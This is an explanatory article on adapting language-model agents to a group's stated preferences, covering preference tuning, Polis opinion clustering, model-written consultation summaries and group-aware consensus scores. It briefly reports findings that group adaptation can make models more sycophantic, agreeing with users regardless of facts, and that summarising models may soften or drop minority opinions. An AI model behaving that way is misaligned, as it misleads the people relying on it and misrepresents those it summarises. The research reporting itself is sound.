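# AI agents adapted to a group's stated preferences: summaries, prompts, fine-tuning and continual learning

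## What a group-tailored agent is and how it is built

A group-tailored agent is a language-model system adapted to the preferences of a defined group of people, such as a town, a profession or the members of an online forum. It may serve the group's members or speak for them. The members say what they want from the system, somebody condenses their answers into a short text or structured profile (a group summary), and a developer uses the summary to instruct or retrain the model. Most of the research belongs to a field called pluralistic alignment, which *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes as the attempt to serve diverse preferences at once instead of a single "Silicon Valley default".

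A hypothetical school district wants to adapt an AI tutor to the 1,000 parents whose children will use it, so it asks them to vote on statements about homework help. The parents fall into two opinion groups, which are sets of people who voted alike, whatever their income, ethnicity or neighbourhood. Group A has 700 parents, who want the tutor to give hints and never a finished solution. Group B has the other 300, who want the tutor to show a worked solution once a child is stuck, since many of them work in the evening and cannot help. Nearly everyone in both groups wants a teacher to be told when a child repeatedly gets stuck.

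### Prompts, fine-tuning and adapters

A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which developers set by first training the model on a very large body of text. Developers can later change the model's behaviour with or without changing its weights.

A group can adapt an agent without changing the model's weights by using the prompt, the text the model receives at the time of use. A prompt can hold standing instructions as well as the user's question, so the district could put "give hints only" at the start of every session and remove it the next day. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) calls this the lightest kind of intervention for that reason.

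Changing the weights usually takes two stages, which *COMPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects questions with good answers, and training makes those answers more probable. For the tutor, these might be pupils' questions with replies that teachers wrote. In the second stage, preference tuning, people pick one of two replies to the same question, and training makes the picked reply more likely relative to the rejected one. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fit a second model, called a reward model, that scores replies by how likely people are to pick them, and then train the language model to score well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats RLHF as one member of a wider family, which also includes methods that learn directly from the comparisons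 without a reward model. *COMPO* uses one of these methods, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which widens the gap in probability between the preferred and the rejected reply, measuring both against a frozen copy of the model from before this stage.

Either stage can change the whole model or only an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained for one purpose and attached to an unchanged base model. The district could keep one adapter for group A and another for group B and swap them. *PROPER* (2025) uses adapters in three stages, first for a whole population, then for a group, and then for a single user.

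### Why pooled feedback serves an average user

Preference tuning normally assumes that all comparisons come from one set of tastes plus some noise. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each reply a single score u and sets the probability that people prefer reply a to reply b at exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b))). The formula does not include who made each choice, so when 700 parents prefer hints and 300 prefer a solution, the fitted scores are the same as for one parent who prefers hints seven times out of ten.

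Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, for a divided population, the fitted scores rank replies by Borda count if the data is unlimited and the pairs are drawn evenly. Borda count is a voting rule that orders options by how often each wins against the others on average.

Tuning the tutor this way can give odd results. Suppose the parents compare three styles of reply: hints only, hints followed by a worked solution, and an immediate worked solution. All 700 parents in group A rank them in that order. All 300 in group B rank hints followed by a solution first, the immediate solution second and hints only last. Hints only wins 70% of its comparisons. Hints followed by a solution wins 30% against hints only and 100% against the immediate solution, which averages 65%, so the tuned tutor gives hints only, the style group B ranks last.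 Now the district adds a bare answer with no working, which group A ranks last and group B ranks just above hints only. Hints only still wins 70%, but hints followed by a solution rises to about 77% because it beats the bare answer every time. The tuned tutor now gives solutions to the children of all 700 parents in group A, even though no parent has changed their mind and those 700 still rank hints only first.

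A Borda count can therefore fail to choose an option that beats every other option head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that when models feel like "the safe average", the mathematics of the training objective may be a cause, along with deliberate safety tuning.

Comparisons also leave out how much a choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical college-advice chatbot whose customers mostly come from high-income families. Most would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. The majority gains slightly, but students who need the grant lose information about how to pay for college.

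*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that RLHF can fail even to give users high satisfaction on average. It describes RLHF as constructing a "mythical" user whose tastes best explain everyone's comparisons, then training the model to satisfy that user. The paper measures a method's distortion, which is the best average satisfaction any permitted model could reach divided by the average satisfaction the method delivers, in the worst case. Training normally also keeps the model close to its starting point. Under that constraint, the distortion of RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially with β, a measure of how reliably people pick the reply they like better. Nash learning from human feedback limits distortion to about β/2, and no method can do better when each person supplies only one comparison. These worst-case results don't show how much satisfaction an ordinary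 deployment loses.

Measurements on older models fit the theory. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) compared models' answers with people's survey answers before and after tuning, using a distance on which 0 means identical distributions. LLaMA2 13B's distance from US respondents rose from 0.37 to 0.53, and every other model tested on the survey questions also moved away from the human answers. The only exception came on a personality questionnaire, where GPT-3 moved closer. The comparison covers every change made between the two versions of each model, so it cannot single out pooled feedback as the cause.

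A different cause is the narrow range of replies that people get to choose from. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) showed 15,000 people in five countries replies to everyday prompts, and ran 21 models on the same prompts. People's choices ranged widely from traditional to secular values, and from an emphasis on security to one on self-expression. The models' English replies clustered at the secular and self-expressive ends of these ranges, and matched 41% of the human preference scores. If people can vote only on replies like these, their votes can't show that they would prefer a different kind.

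### Groups as a middle course

A separate model for every person would avoid the averaging, but one person supplies little data and a model for each costs a lot. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026), a benchmark that tests models on online communities, calls the group a "middle ground" between one model for everyone and one for each person. PROPER's group stage makes up for sparse personal data. Kumar and colleagues add that community-level preferences avoid the privacy worries of individual feedback.

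The case for adapting an agent to a group depends on whether its members agree with one another more than with outsiders on the question at hand. Lin and Wei assume high agreement within social clusters. Wu and Bodhwani caution that people within a demographic group can vary widely, and that each finer division leaves fewer respondents to estimate from. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) reports that, in all seven models it tested, giving the model a person's demographic profile pulled its responses toward the centre of the group at the expense of individual differences. Opinion groups represent their members better, but only on the statements people voted on. The 700 parents who agree about hints may still disagree about sex education. Adapting an agent to the whole district leaves the same problem of disagreement on a smaller scale, because the district is itself split 700 to 300.

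### The process in order

The first step is to define the group. A school district adapting an agent to parents' preferences, for example, has to decide whether "parents" includes guardians, families who will join next year and people who do not read English. The district then collects input through votes, comparisons between replies, interviews or free text, and someone summarises it. The same votes could be summarised as "parents prefer hints" or as "seven in ten parents want hints only, three in ten want a solution when a child is stuck, nearly all want the teacher told". Only the longer summary includes the parents who want a solution, so a model given the shorter one cannot take their preference into account.

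The developer can then put the summary into the prompt unchanged, or turn it into a constitution, a written list of principles that guides training, as in Collective Constitutional AI, a method for training a model on the values of a target population. The developer can also skip the written summary and fine-tune the model on the parents' own comparisons. The agent later needs updating as families leave, new ones arrive, and opinions shift after a term of use. Continual learning means doing this repeatedly without losing what the system learned before.

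The last step is to check the result, and a single score for fit is not enough. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) adapted four models to 13 demographic groups using three methods. With the same budget, the match between the model's opinions and the group's improved more for some groups than for others. The adaptation also changed how readily the models agreed with users regardless of the facts, and the pattern of change differed by group. A tutor adapted to a group of parents could therefore come closer to their views on homework but become worse at telling a child that an answer is wrong.

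### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

The check should look for different things depending on how the agent is meant to handle disagreement. Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three aims in 2024, and Wu and Bodhwani still use them to organise the field. Suppose someone asks the tutor whether a homework tutor should show a child the full solution.

| Aim | What the tutor answers | What a tester checks |
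|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Some parents want hints only, so that the child does the thinking; others want a worked solution once the child is stuck, so that the evening is not lost. | Does the answer cover the views parents hold, and only those? |
| Steerable pluralism, steered to group B | Yes, once the child has tried and is stuck. | Does the answer match what group B's members said? |
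| Distributional pluralism | One view each time; over 1,000 separate askings, hints only about 700 times and the solution about 300 times. | Do the shares match the parents' shares? |

Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of ideas that a public regards as acceptable. Wu and Bodhwani score it by coverage, the share of people's views that the model presents, and validity, the share of the model's views that people hold. Coverage alone would reward a model for inventing positions. Sorensen and colleagues warn that defining the window badly can create false balance. Earlier systems produced the range of views by using one model to merge the output of several community-specific models. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to produce it directly.

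Distributional pluralism suits a simulation of the parents better than it suits a tutor, because a tutor that randomly gives a child a hint one day and a full solution the next behaves in a way that neither group of parents asked for.

Most group-tailored agents aim at steerable pluralism, but a model can move in the direction a group prefers and still end up matching the group less well. Wu and Bodhwani propose a test that subtracts the model's distance from the group with the instruction from its distance without it. Suppose a tutor with no instruction favours giving only hints in 50% of its answers, compared with 70% among the parents, a distance of 20 points. The district then prompts it with "parents prefer hints", and it favours giving only hints every time. It is now 30 points away, 10 further than before. A good score for the whole population can also hide errors about the groups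 within it. If two groups of equal size choose an option 80% and 20% of the time, a model that swaps their rates still matches the overall 50%.

Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that steering to a whole population leaves its disagreements in place, and suggest that an Overton approach may then be needed within the steered one. The district would want that combination, a tutor that follows its parents' preferences and accounts for their disagreements. There is little research on it. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 works that state both an aim and a real reference group, and none of them tested Overton pluralism within a country or a subgroup.

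### Assistants and delegates

The district could use its adapted model as an assistant or as a delegate. As an assistant, the model tutors children at home, and a parent who dislikes a reply can complain about it. As a delegate, it takes part in a meeting on homework policy in place of parents who cannot come. *AI Delegates with a Dual Focus* (2024) describes the same step for individuals, from voice assistants such as Siri that carry out tasks for their owner to agents that represent the owner in dealings with others. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) built agents that each interview a person and then argue for that person in a discussion with other agents, while a separate agent drafts and revises the policy. They designed the agents to represent individuals but note that the agents could represent communities.

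Political theory uses "delegate" more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes a delegate as someone who follows constituents' preferences and a trustee as someone who follows their own judgment of the right course. An agent for 1,000 divided parents cannot be purely a delegate in that sense, because the parents' votes do not determine when it should give up group B's demand to win something for group A.

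A delegate also needs a different test from an assistant. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) argue that copying a person's words is the wrong standard. It is too strict because a representative can phrase things differently without doing harm, and too lenient because small errors can build up over several rounds of discussion. They instead run the decision procedure with the real people, run it again with agents in their place, and measure the gap between the participants' expected payoffs. The score is the largest gap across a family of procedures, so an agent that does well in one meeting format but badly in another scores badly.

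An agent's skill in argument is poor evidence that it reflects its group's opinions. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared simulated citizens with a real deliberative poll, in which members of the public discuss an issue and give their opinions. The agents produced reasoned, varied arguments and responded to one another, but their opinions did not reliably match the pattern of opinion in the population they represented.

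## Defining the group and collecting its preferences

Before anyone can write a summary, the school district has to decide which parents count as a group and how to find out what they want. With some methods, it collects the preferences first and derives the groups from them.

### Four ways to draw the boundary

The district could start from a demographic category, such as parents who speak Somali at home, or from a community that people chose to join, such as a parents' online forum. It could also form opinion groups from votes, or use latent groups, which are patterns a model infers from many people's choices. Latent groups may not match any group that people would recognise.

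| Boundary | What it assumes | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic category | People who share the attribute also share the relevant preferences | Members who disagree with the typical member, and people who fit none of the categories |
| Self-selected community | People who joined and stayed accept the community's norms | People who never joined, who left, or who read without posting |
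| Opinion group | Votes on these particular statements reflect the divisions that matter | People who cast too few votes, and people whose view no statement expresses |
| Latent group | A pattern that predicts choices corresponds to preferences people really share | People with too few recorded choices, and people who fit several patterns equally well |

Demographic categories are the easiest to check, and Wu and Bodhwani recommend them for defining and auditing a reference population. On some questions, though, they reveal very little about what people think. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*, studied 348 people who had labelled English tweets as sexist or not. They clustered these people by how often each person answered yes, how often they agreed with the majority, and how evenly they divided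 their answers between yes and no. The three clusters had average yes rates of 22%, 44% and 64%. None of gender, age, ethnicity, education or country was significantly associated with cluster membership on its own, though combinations of them might be. The clusters may also reflect more than people's outlooks, because each set of six people labelled a different batch of about 57 tweets, and some people may have answered yes more often because their batch contained more sexism.

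Kumar and colleagues used communities as their groups. Members at least choose to join a community, but they may not share its preferences. For example, a parent may join a forum to see the school calendar and dislike the way people there talk about homework.

In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) identified latent groups by clustering raters with similar preferences while training a separate reward model for each cluster. The separate models had a higher win rate on a set of Reddit summaries, but better prediction doesn't prove that the clusters are real constituencies. Wu and Bodhwani suggest checking whether the same groups appear when researchers resample the data, whether group membership predicts answers to new questions, and whether it improves predictions already based on a few of the person's earlier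 answers. Latent groups also have a practical drawback for the district, because a parent who doesn't know they belong to "cluster 3" can hardly object to a summary of it.

### How Polis finds opinion groups

Polis is open-source consultation software that governments in several countries have used. Collective Constitutional AI used it to collect public input. An organiser describes the topic and usually supplies some opening statements, called seeds. Participants see one statement at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. They can also submit their own statements for others to vote on.

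*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes how the software uses votes to group participants. The software builds a matrix with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and records agree as +1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. Many cells are empty because many participants never see many of the statements. Polis fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement. It removes anyone who cast fewer than seven votes, a threshold that Small and colleagues call "somewhat arbitrary".

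Principal component analysis then reduces the many columns to two dimensions. It finds the combination of statements on which people's votes vary most, then the combination that captures the most remaining variation, and gives each person a position on both. On the resulting map, people who voted alike are close together.

Someone who voted on only a few statements has a row of mostly averages, which pulls them towards the centre of the map whatever their opinions are. Polis partly corrects for this by multiplying their distance from the centre by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that person voted on. A parent who voted on 25 of 100 statements therefore moves to twice their original distance from the centre.

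Polis then groups the people on the map with K-means clustering. This method places K centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats. Polis first forms up to 100 small clusters to speed up the display, then combines them into two to five opinion groups. It uses the silhouette coefficient to choose the number of groups. The coefficient is high when people are close to their own group and far from the others. To keep the number from flickering as votes arrive, Polis changes it only after a new number has scored best four times in a row. Polis also uses the groups to calculate other results, including group-aware consensus, a score that is high only when a statement has support in every group.

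K-means is an old method that finds a limited range of patterns, but The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that maintains Polis, values it for being predictable and easy to interpret.

### How statements and cluster counts change the groups

Suppose the district puts eight statements to a vote, six about worked solutions and two about whether the tutor should keep a record of a child's questions. Ana and Ben oppose worked solutions, while Cara and Dev want them. Ana and Cara want a record, while Ben and Dev don't. Ana differs from Ben on two statements and from Cara on six, so if the software forms two groups, it puts Ana with Ben. If the district had instead written two statements about solutions and six about records, Ana would differ from Ben on six and from Cara on two, and the software would put her with Cara, even though no parent's views had changed. If the software formed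 four groups, each parent would be in a different one.

The organiser has a lot of influence over which preferences are collected. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants each. Organisers wrote a median of 23 seed statements before opening a conversation. They later rejected nearly half of all statements participants submitted, although a few very large conversations account for much of that total. Polis ignores rejected statements when it forms groups, and doesn't tell participants whether the organiser accepted theirs. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges that seeding and moderation can silence people or bias the results.

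The software also affects which statements get votes, because it selects what each participant sees next. Its priority formula includes the fraction (agree votes + 1)/(all votes + 2) and squares the result. After ten votes, this fraction is 11/12 for a statement that everyone supported and 1/12 for one that everyone opposed, so the popular statement gets 121 times the priority if all else is equal. A statement from group B that the first ten voters dislike might therefore reach few of the parents who would have supported it. Gelauff also found that a bug disabled this weighting from March 2025 to July 2026, so the date of a conversation affects which statements its participants saw.

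The number of groups is just as uncertain. Polis reported two groups in 85 of the 114 conversations with a recorded count. Two is its minimum, so it will normally divide even a public that broadly agrees. Each calculation also starts from the result of the previous one, so the final groups depend on the order in which votes arrived. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number stayed the same in 70 of 112 conversations, rose in 33 and fell in 9. He doesn't claim that the new numbers are more correct.

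Researchers sometimes have good reasons not to use the clustering with the highest silhouette score. For the Spanish-language raters that Mohammadi and colleagues studied, the score was highest with two clusters, but one of them would have combined people who called 7% of tweets sexist with people who called 89% sexist, so the researchers used three. Yang and Bachmann (2025), in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, needed groups of equal size for a citizens' committee that funds culture in Winterthur, Switzerland. K-means often produces uneven groups, so they divided the map of opinions into wedges with six or seven people in each.

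According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* page, there is no one "right way" to find the groups. Gelauff advises organisers to run their own analysis once voting has closed. The district could try several numbers of clusters, leaving out some of the statements each time. If group B appears only when six of the eight statements are about worked solutions, it reflects the choice of statements more than the parents' views.

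### Surveys, interviews and ranked answers

Besides counting votes, the district can survey or interview parents. It can send a survey to a random sample of parents and compare their answers directly because everyone gets the same questions, but parents can answer only the questions it asks. An interview lets a parent raise a new issue and explain it. Many parents in group B want worked solutions because they work in the evening, and a district that knew this might offer a staffed homework line instead, an option that votes alone would not have suggested. Similarly, Wu and Bodhwani note that a model that matches how often people give each answer hasn't necessarily captured their reasons. However, interviews take much more time per person, and someone has to turn the transcripts into a form that can be compared.

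Ranked answers, such as the comparisons between replies in preference tuning, don't record how strongly each person feels. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) shows that when raters are anonymous and have different preferences, their choices alone aren't enough to determine the population's average preference. The paper proposes also recording how long each choice takes. It models a decision as evidence building up until it reaches a threshold, so a stronger preference tends to produce a faster choice. The paper proves that, under this model, its estimate approaches the true average as more data is collected, even if each person makes only one choice.

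Response times could be a misleading measure of preference strength in practice. Gelauff found that Polis participants took about 10% longer to vote when they disagreed with the majority than when they agreed with it. They may have weaker preferences when they disagree, or they may hesitate before taking an unpopular position. If they hesitate, a method that treats slow answers as weak preferences would underestimate how strongly the minority feels.

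### Reading preferences from accepted content

The district could also look at what parents already do on their forum instead of asking them. Upvotes, replies and moderators' decisions are plentiful, and in some communities they may be the only practical source. In *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, Gerard and Volkova (2026) wanted to adapt models to online support communities for people with eating disorders, where asking members to rate examples could retraumatise them.

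Their method, density-guided response optimisation (DGRO), starts with an encoder, a model that converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list is a position in a space with many dimensions. Given a new post, DGRO finds the 150 most similar past posts and collects the replies that the community accepted there. It then scores a candidate reply by how densely those accepted replies surround it:

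score(x) = log [ (1/n) × Σ exp(−‖x − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²) ]

Here x is the candidate's position, xⱼ is the position of the jth of the n accepted replies, and σ sets how quickly an accepted reply's influence fades with distance. If parents usually answer questions about fractions by suggesting a drawing, a reply that suggests a drawing scores higher than one that gives the answer. DGRO labels the higher-scoring of two candidates as preferred and the other as rejected, then passes the pair to DPO as if a person had chosen between them.

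Gerard and Volkova first tested the score on pairs of replies from seven Reddit communities whose members had voted on them. The denser reply had more support in 57% to 72% of pairs, depending on the community, compared with 50% for guessing. A reward model trained on people's recorded preferences picked the reply with more support in 65% to 80% of pairs. The gap between the score and the reward model was two points on a history forum and 16 on a social science forum. Comparing each reply with a random sample of replies from the whole community, instead of with replies to similar posts, gave worse results in all seven communities.

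The test is limited evidence about acceptance because the pool of past replies mixed those voters preferred with those they did not, with no record of which was which. It shows that typical replies tend to attract more votes than unusual ones, but not that density can separate the replies a community accepts from others posted there. Accuracy also rose with the strength of members' agreement (a rank correlation of 0.48), so the score is least useful on questions that divide a community.

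The second test used three eating-disorder communities, on Reddit, Twitter and specialist forums, and a Russian-language community that documents conflict. Gerard and Volkova trained Pythia-2.8B, a small model from 2023, and had three language models from 2025 compare its replies with those of other versions. The DGRO version won 72% to 81% of comparisons with an unadapted model, and 60% to 66% with a model that had examples from the community in its prompt. It won only 54% to 58% against the strongest alternative, a model given supervised fine-tuning on the community's own posts. The Reddit figure for that last comparison is uncertain, because the paper's text gives 58.8% and its table 53.8%, with a margin of 3.1 points. On 200 examples, the model judges matched the majority of three domain experts 78% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another only moderately.

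A perfect score on these tests would not mean that members endorsed the result. The acceptance signals included replies and the continuation of a thread, but people also reply to object. Moderators may leave a post up because they never saw it. If a moderator of the parents' forum deletes every complaint about homework, DGRO will treat complaints as something parents reject. Gerard and Volkova accept the general point, and describe acceptance as evidence of how norms work in practice, shaped by moderators and the platform's design. People who only read, or who have left, contribute nothing to this evidence. Coordinated voting could distort it, and a community that accepts harmful advice would train a model to give it.

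DGRO also ranks candidate replies when neither is good. In one example, members were discussing whether pharmacies could safely sell their own versions of the drug semaglutide. One candidate reply asked a question about the shortage and the other described the keto diet, and DGRO ranked the keto reply higher. Gerard and Volkova recommend the method only for stable communities with established norms and enough posts, and say that small or polarised ones still need explicit human supervision. The method is therefore a poor match for the district's parents, who are split 700 to 300 on the main question.

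### Who takes part

Participation in consultations is usually low. Small, Vendrov and colleagues regard a Polis conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, as a success because 2,000 of about 65,000 residents took part, or roughly 3%, compared with a typical 0.1% to 0.3% for a town of that size. Some participants are also left out of the results, because Polis assigns a group only to people who cast at least seven votes or vote on every available statement. Across the conversations Gelauff studied, a quarter of participants cast six votes or fewer in their first session, and under a tenth came back for a second.

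Low turnout does the most harm when some groups vote at lower rates than others. If 40% of the 700 parents in group A vote but only 15% of the 300 in group B do, because the rest are at work, the district receives 280 votes from A and 45 from B. Group B then casts 14% of the votes, although it makes up 30% of the parents.

Even a random sample gives imprecise estimates for small groups. For a share p among n people, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Suppose the district surveys 300 parents at random and 30 of them speak Somali at home. If those 30 split evenly on worked solutions, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/30), or about 18 percentage points, so true support among Somali-speaking parents could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 68%. Halving the margin would take four times as many people. The margin for the difference between two such groups is larger, at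 about 25 points.

Opinion groups can be almost as small. A quarter of the conversations Gelauff studied had 176 participants or fewer. If Polis divided 176 people into five groups, the maximum it allows, the groups would average about 35 people. The margin of error for 35 people would be about 17 percentage points if they were a random sample, but they are volunteers.

Survey researchers often correct for uneven turnout by weighting, or counting the answers of an under-represented group more heavily. If only six Somali-speaking parents answer instead of 30, the district can count each answer five times. This restores the group's share of the total, but the estimate is still based on six people. The district can weight only by characteristics it already knows, such as home language, and the correction works only if the parents who answered resemble those who did not. Researchers can also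 use partial pooling, which moves the estimate for a small group towards the results for other groups. Wu and Bodhwani accept this method if researchers state their assumptions, but it can hide the difference the district is looking for.

None of these corrections can restore an opinion that nobody voiced. If Somali-speaking parents want the tutor to explain homework in Somali, but no statement mentions it and none of the six brings it up, the count is zero, and multiplying it by five doesn't change it. Wu and Bodhwani note that training likewise can't recover options that the data never included. The district would have to interview parents who usually stay away from consultations and add what they want to the statements before the vote opens.

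## Turning a group's input into a summary

After the consultation, the school district has a table of votes and, say, 600 written comments. Board members won't read all of that before a meeting, and a developer needs a much shorter text to instruct the tutor. Whoever writes the summary decides which parents' preferences reach the tutor.

### Prose, principles, rubrics and profiles

The district could write its summary as a prose report, a list of principles, a scored rubric or a numerical value profile.

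| Form | What the district might write | What easily goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Prose report | Most parents want hints only. About three in ten want a worked solution once a child is stuck, often because they work in the evening. | Opinions the writer left out, and exact numbers |
| List of principles | Give hints first. Tell the teacher when a child repeatedly gets stuck. | Reasons, and which principle wins when two conflict |
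| Scored rubric | Gives a hint before any solution: +8. Gives an answer with no working: −9. | Criteria nobody wrote, and disagreement behind an average score |
| Value profile | Independence 7.2 out of 10, convenience 4.1 out of 10 | What the tutor should do in a particular case |

A prose summary can include conditions and reasons, but two developers could build quite different tutors from the same paragraph. A list of principles, such as the constitution in Collective Constitutional AI, is easier to apply, but it needs an order of priority because principles like "give hints first" and "save parents time" can conflict. A rubric gives each criterion a weight, so a tester can score any of the tutor's replies.

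A value profile is the most compact form and the easiest to update, but its averages can fail to match anyone's preferences. If group A rates independence at 9 and group B rates it at 3, the average across all 1,000 parents is 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 3, or 7.2. A tutor set to 7.2 would be too lenient for one group and too strict for the other. The district would do better to store each group's profile along with the group's size.

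### From comments to a report

Talk to the City is an open-source tool that uses a language model to turn comments, survey answers or interview transcripts into a prose report. Suppose a parent writes, "I get home at nine and can't sit down with her, so show her how it's done. But tell the teacher if it keeps happening." *How Can AI Be Used to Inform Policymaking?* (Turan and McKenzie, 2024) describes the steps such a comment goes through.

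The model first reads all the comments together and writes a two-level list of topics, such as "help at home" with "worked solutions" beneath it. It then extracts the claims from each comment in turn and files each claim under a subtopic, with the quotation it came from. This parent's comment would produce two claims, one about worked solutions and one about telling the teacher. The model next compares the claims within each subtopic and merges those that mean the same thing, keeping all the quotations. The software then sorts the topics by their number of claims and produces an interactive web page. A board member can open "worked solutions", see the claims, and read the parents' own words behind each one.

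The AI Objectives Institute's product page, *Talk to the City*, describes a different order: the model extracts the arguments first, then groups similar ones. The order could affect unusual opinions, because a model that chooses the topics first has to put a comment that fits none of them under a poor match or leave it out.

The tool has also had chatbots for its clusters. In *Scaling Deliberation @ Intelligent Cooperation Workshop*, McKenzie presents them as a way to hold discussions with diverse viewpoints. A board member could ask the chatbot for the parents who want worked solutions whether a staffed homework line would do instead. If none of those parents had mentioned a homework line, the answer would be a guess, and the board member would have no quotation to check it against. Such answers are better treated as questions to put to the parents than as part of the summary.

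The main attraction of automated summaries is their low cost. According to the AI Objectives Institute's May 2024 *Process Card*, a report on about 100 paragraph-length responses usually costs less than $10. By comparison, Small and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a successful Polis consultation needs dozens of hours of human analysis before its results are ready to give to a mayor.

### Errors and omissions in model-written summaries

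Turan and McKenzie report a test in which interviewees checked the tool's accuracy. The AI Objectives Institute worked with Silent Cry, a non-profit that supports formerly incarcerated people and their families, to interview 12 people in Michigan, ten of whom had been in prison. GPT-4 extracted 529 claims from about eight hours of video. The participants reviewed all of them and flagged 26 (4.9%). Seven were inaccurate, four were under the wrong topic, and 15 were duplicates or claims that participants wanted removed for other reasons. The team corrected 11 and deleted the other 15.

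Six participants flagged no errors, while one flagged errors in five of 37 claims. The *Process Card* is less favourable about the tool's reports in general, reporting that up to 10% of the extracted opinions were redundant or under the wrong topic. It also notes that the model used the word "convict", which went against the norms of the people it was describing.

Participants could flag only claims the model had produced, so the 4.9% doesn't include anything the model left out. Turan and McKenzie describe a woman who could not find housing after prison and moved into an abandoned house because she felt safer there than on the street. She repaired it over several years, and the owner eventually signed it over to her. No version of the report included her story among the quotations about housing. The general claim that people need better access to housing did appear, but it is much less useful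 to a policymaker. The report could similarly omit the circumstances of the parent who gets home at nine if it keeps "some parents want worked solutions" and drops the reason.

Merging similar claims causes another kind of error. In late 2023, Taiwan's AI Assembly used the tool on transcripts from workshops where more than 400 people had discussed the future of AI. One participant asked whether smart wheelchairs would reduce patients' trips to hospital, and another asked whether technology would reduce the number of people accompanying patients. The model merged these into a claim that technology may reduce how often caregivers visit the hospital. The wheelchair question was about patients' visits, and both participants had asked questions rather than made claims. Turan and McKenzie attribute errors like this to a trade-off between brevity and clarity. They kept the clearer version of the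 report, though its many topics made it hard to skim.

Short summaries have little room for the opinions of small minorities, even when the model makes no mistakes. If 12 of the district's 600 comments (2%) ask for explanations in Somali, a 200-word summary that gave every opinion proportional space would have four words for that request. The writer has to give rare opinions more than their share of space or leave some out, and a tool that sorts topics by number of comments will tend to put the rare ones at the bottom.

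Turan and McKenzie also suspect that safety training makes some opinions harder to summarise faithfully. Developers often use RLHF to make a model's output less offensive, and a model trained this way might soften an opinion that many people find objectionable. That would be a serious fault, because a summary has to report what members said, including opinions the model wouldn't normally generate.

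These results come from GPT-4, and later models probably make fewer plain errors like those participants flagged. The district can test whichever model it uses for omissions. It could add 20 comments expressing an opinion no parent holds to a copy of the 600 comments, then summarise the copy ten times. If only four of the ten summaries include the planted opinion, the model is probably omitting real opinions of that size too. Repeating the test with five planted comments would show how often the model omits opinions held by fewer parents.

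### Choosing statements by group-aware consensus

Votes give the district a way to choose what goes into the summary without relying on a model's judgment. It could list the statements with the most support overall, but then 700 parents could fill the list without the other 300. Polis offers group-aware consensus instead, which multiplies together the estimated level of agreement in each opinion group:

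score = product over all groups of (1 + agrees in the group) / (2 + votes in the group)

The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate at one half when a group hasn't voted, and stop a few early votes from producing a score of exactly 0 or 1. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, part of the software's documentation, describes the same calculation in words under that slightly different name. In both the documentation and the paper by Small and colleagues, the calculation divides by all votes, including passes, so a parent who passes lowers the score as much as one who disagrees.

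Suppose the parents vote on two statements. The first is that the tutor should still give only hints in the week before an exam. 630 of the 700 parents in group A and 60 of the 300 in group B agree. The second is that the tutor should explain a mistake before the child tries again. 490 parents in group A and 210 in group B agree.

| Statement | Overall support | Group A | Group B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
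| Keep to hints before exams | 69% | 631/702 = 0.899 | 61/302 = 0.202 | 0.18 |
| Explain mistakes first | 70% | 491/702 = 0.699 | 211/302 = 0.699 | 0.49 |

The two statements differ by one percentage point in overall support, but the second statement's score is well over twice the first's. The Computational Democracy Project intends this, so that even one small group united against a statement can keep that statement's score low. It expects statements with 70% to 80% support in every group to score highest.

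The score doesn't show which group objected. If 140 parents in group A and 270 in group B want worked solutions before exams, that statement also scores 0.18, although only 41% of parents support it. The score also leaves out people's reasons and how strongly they feel. It can be fairly high even when a group has never seen the statement. With no votes from group B, the exam statement would score 0.899 × 0.5, or 0.45, close to the score of the statement that both groups support.

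Scores from different consultations are not comparable either, because each extra group multiplies the score by another number below 1. A statement with 70% support in every group scores 0.49 if there are two groups and 0.17 if there are five. The district should therefore use the score to rank statements within one consultation, and print each group's support beside the score.

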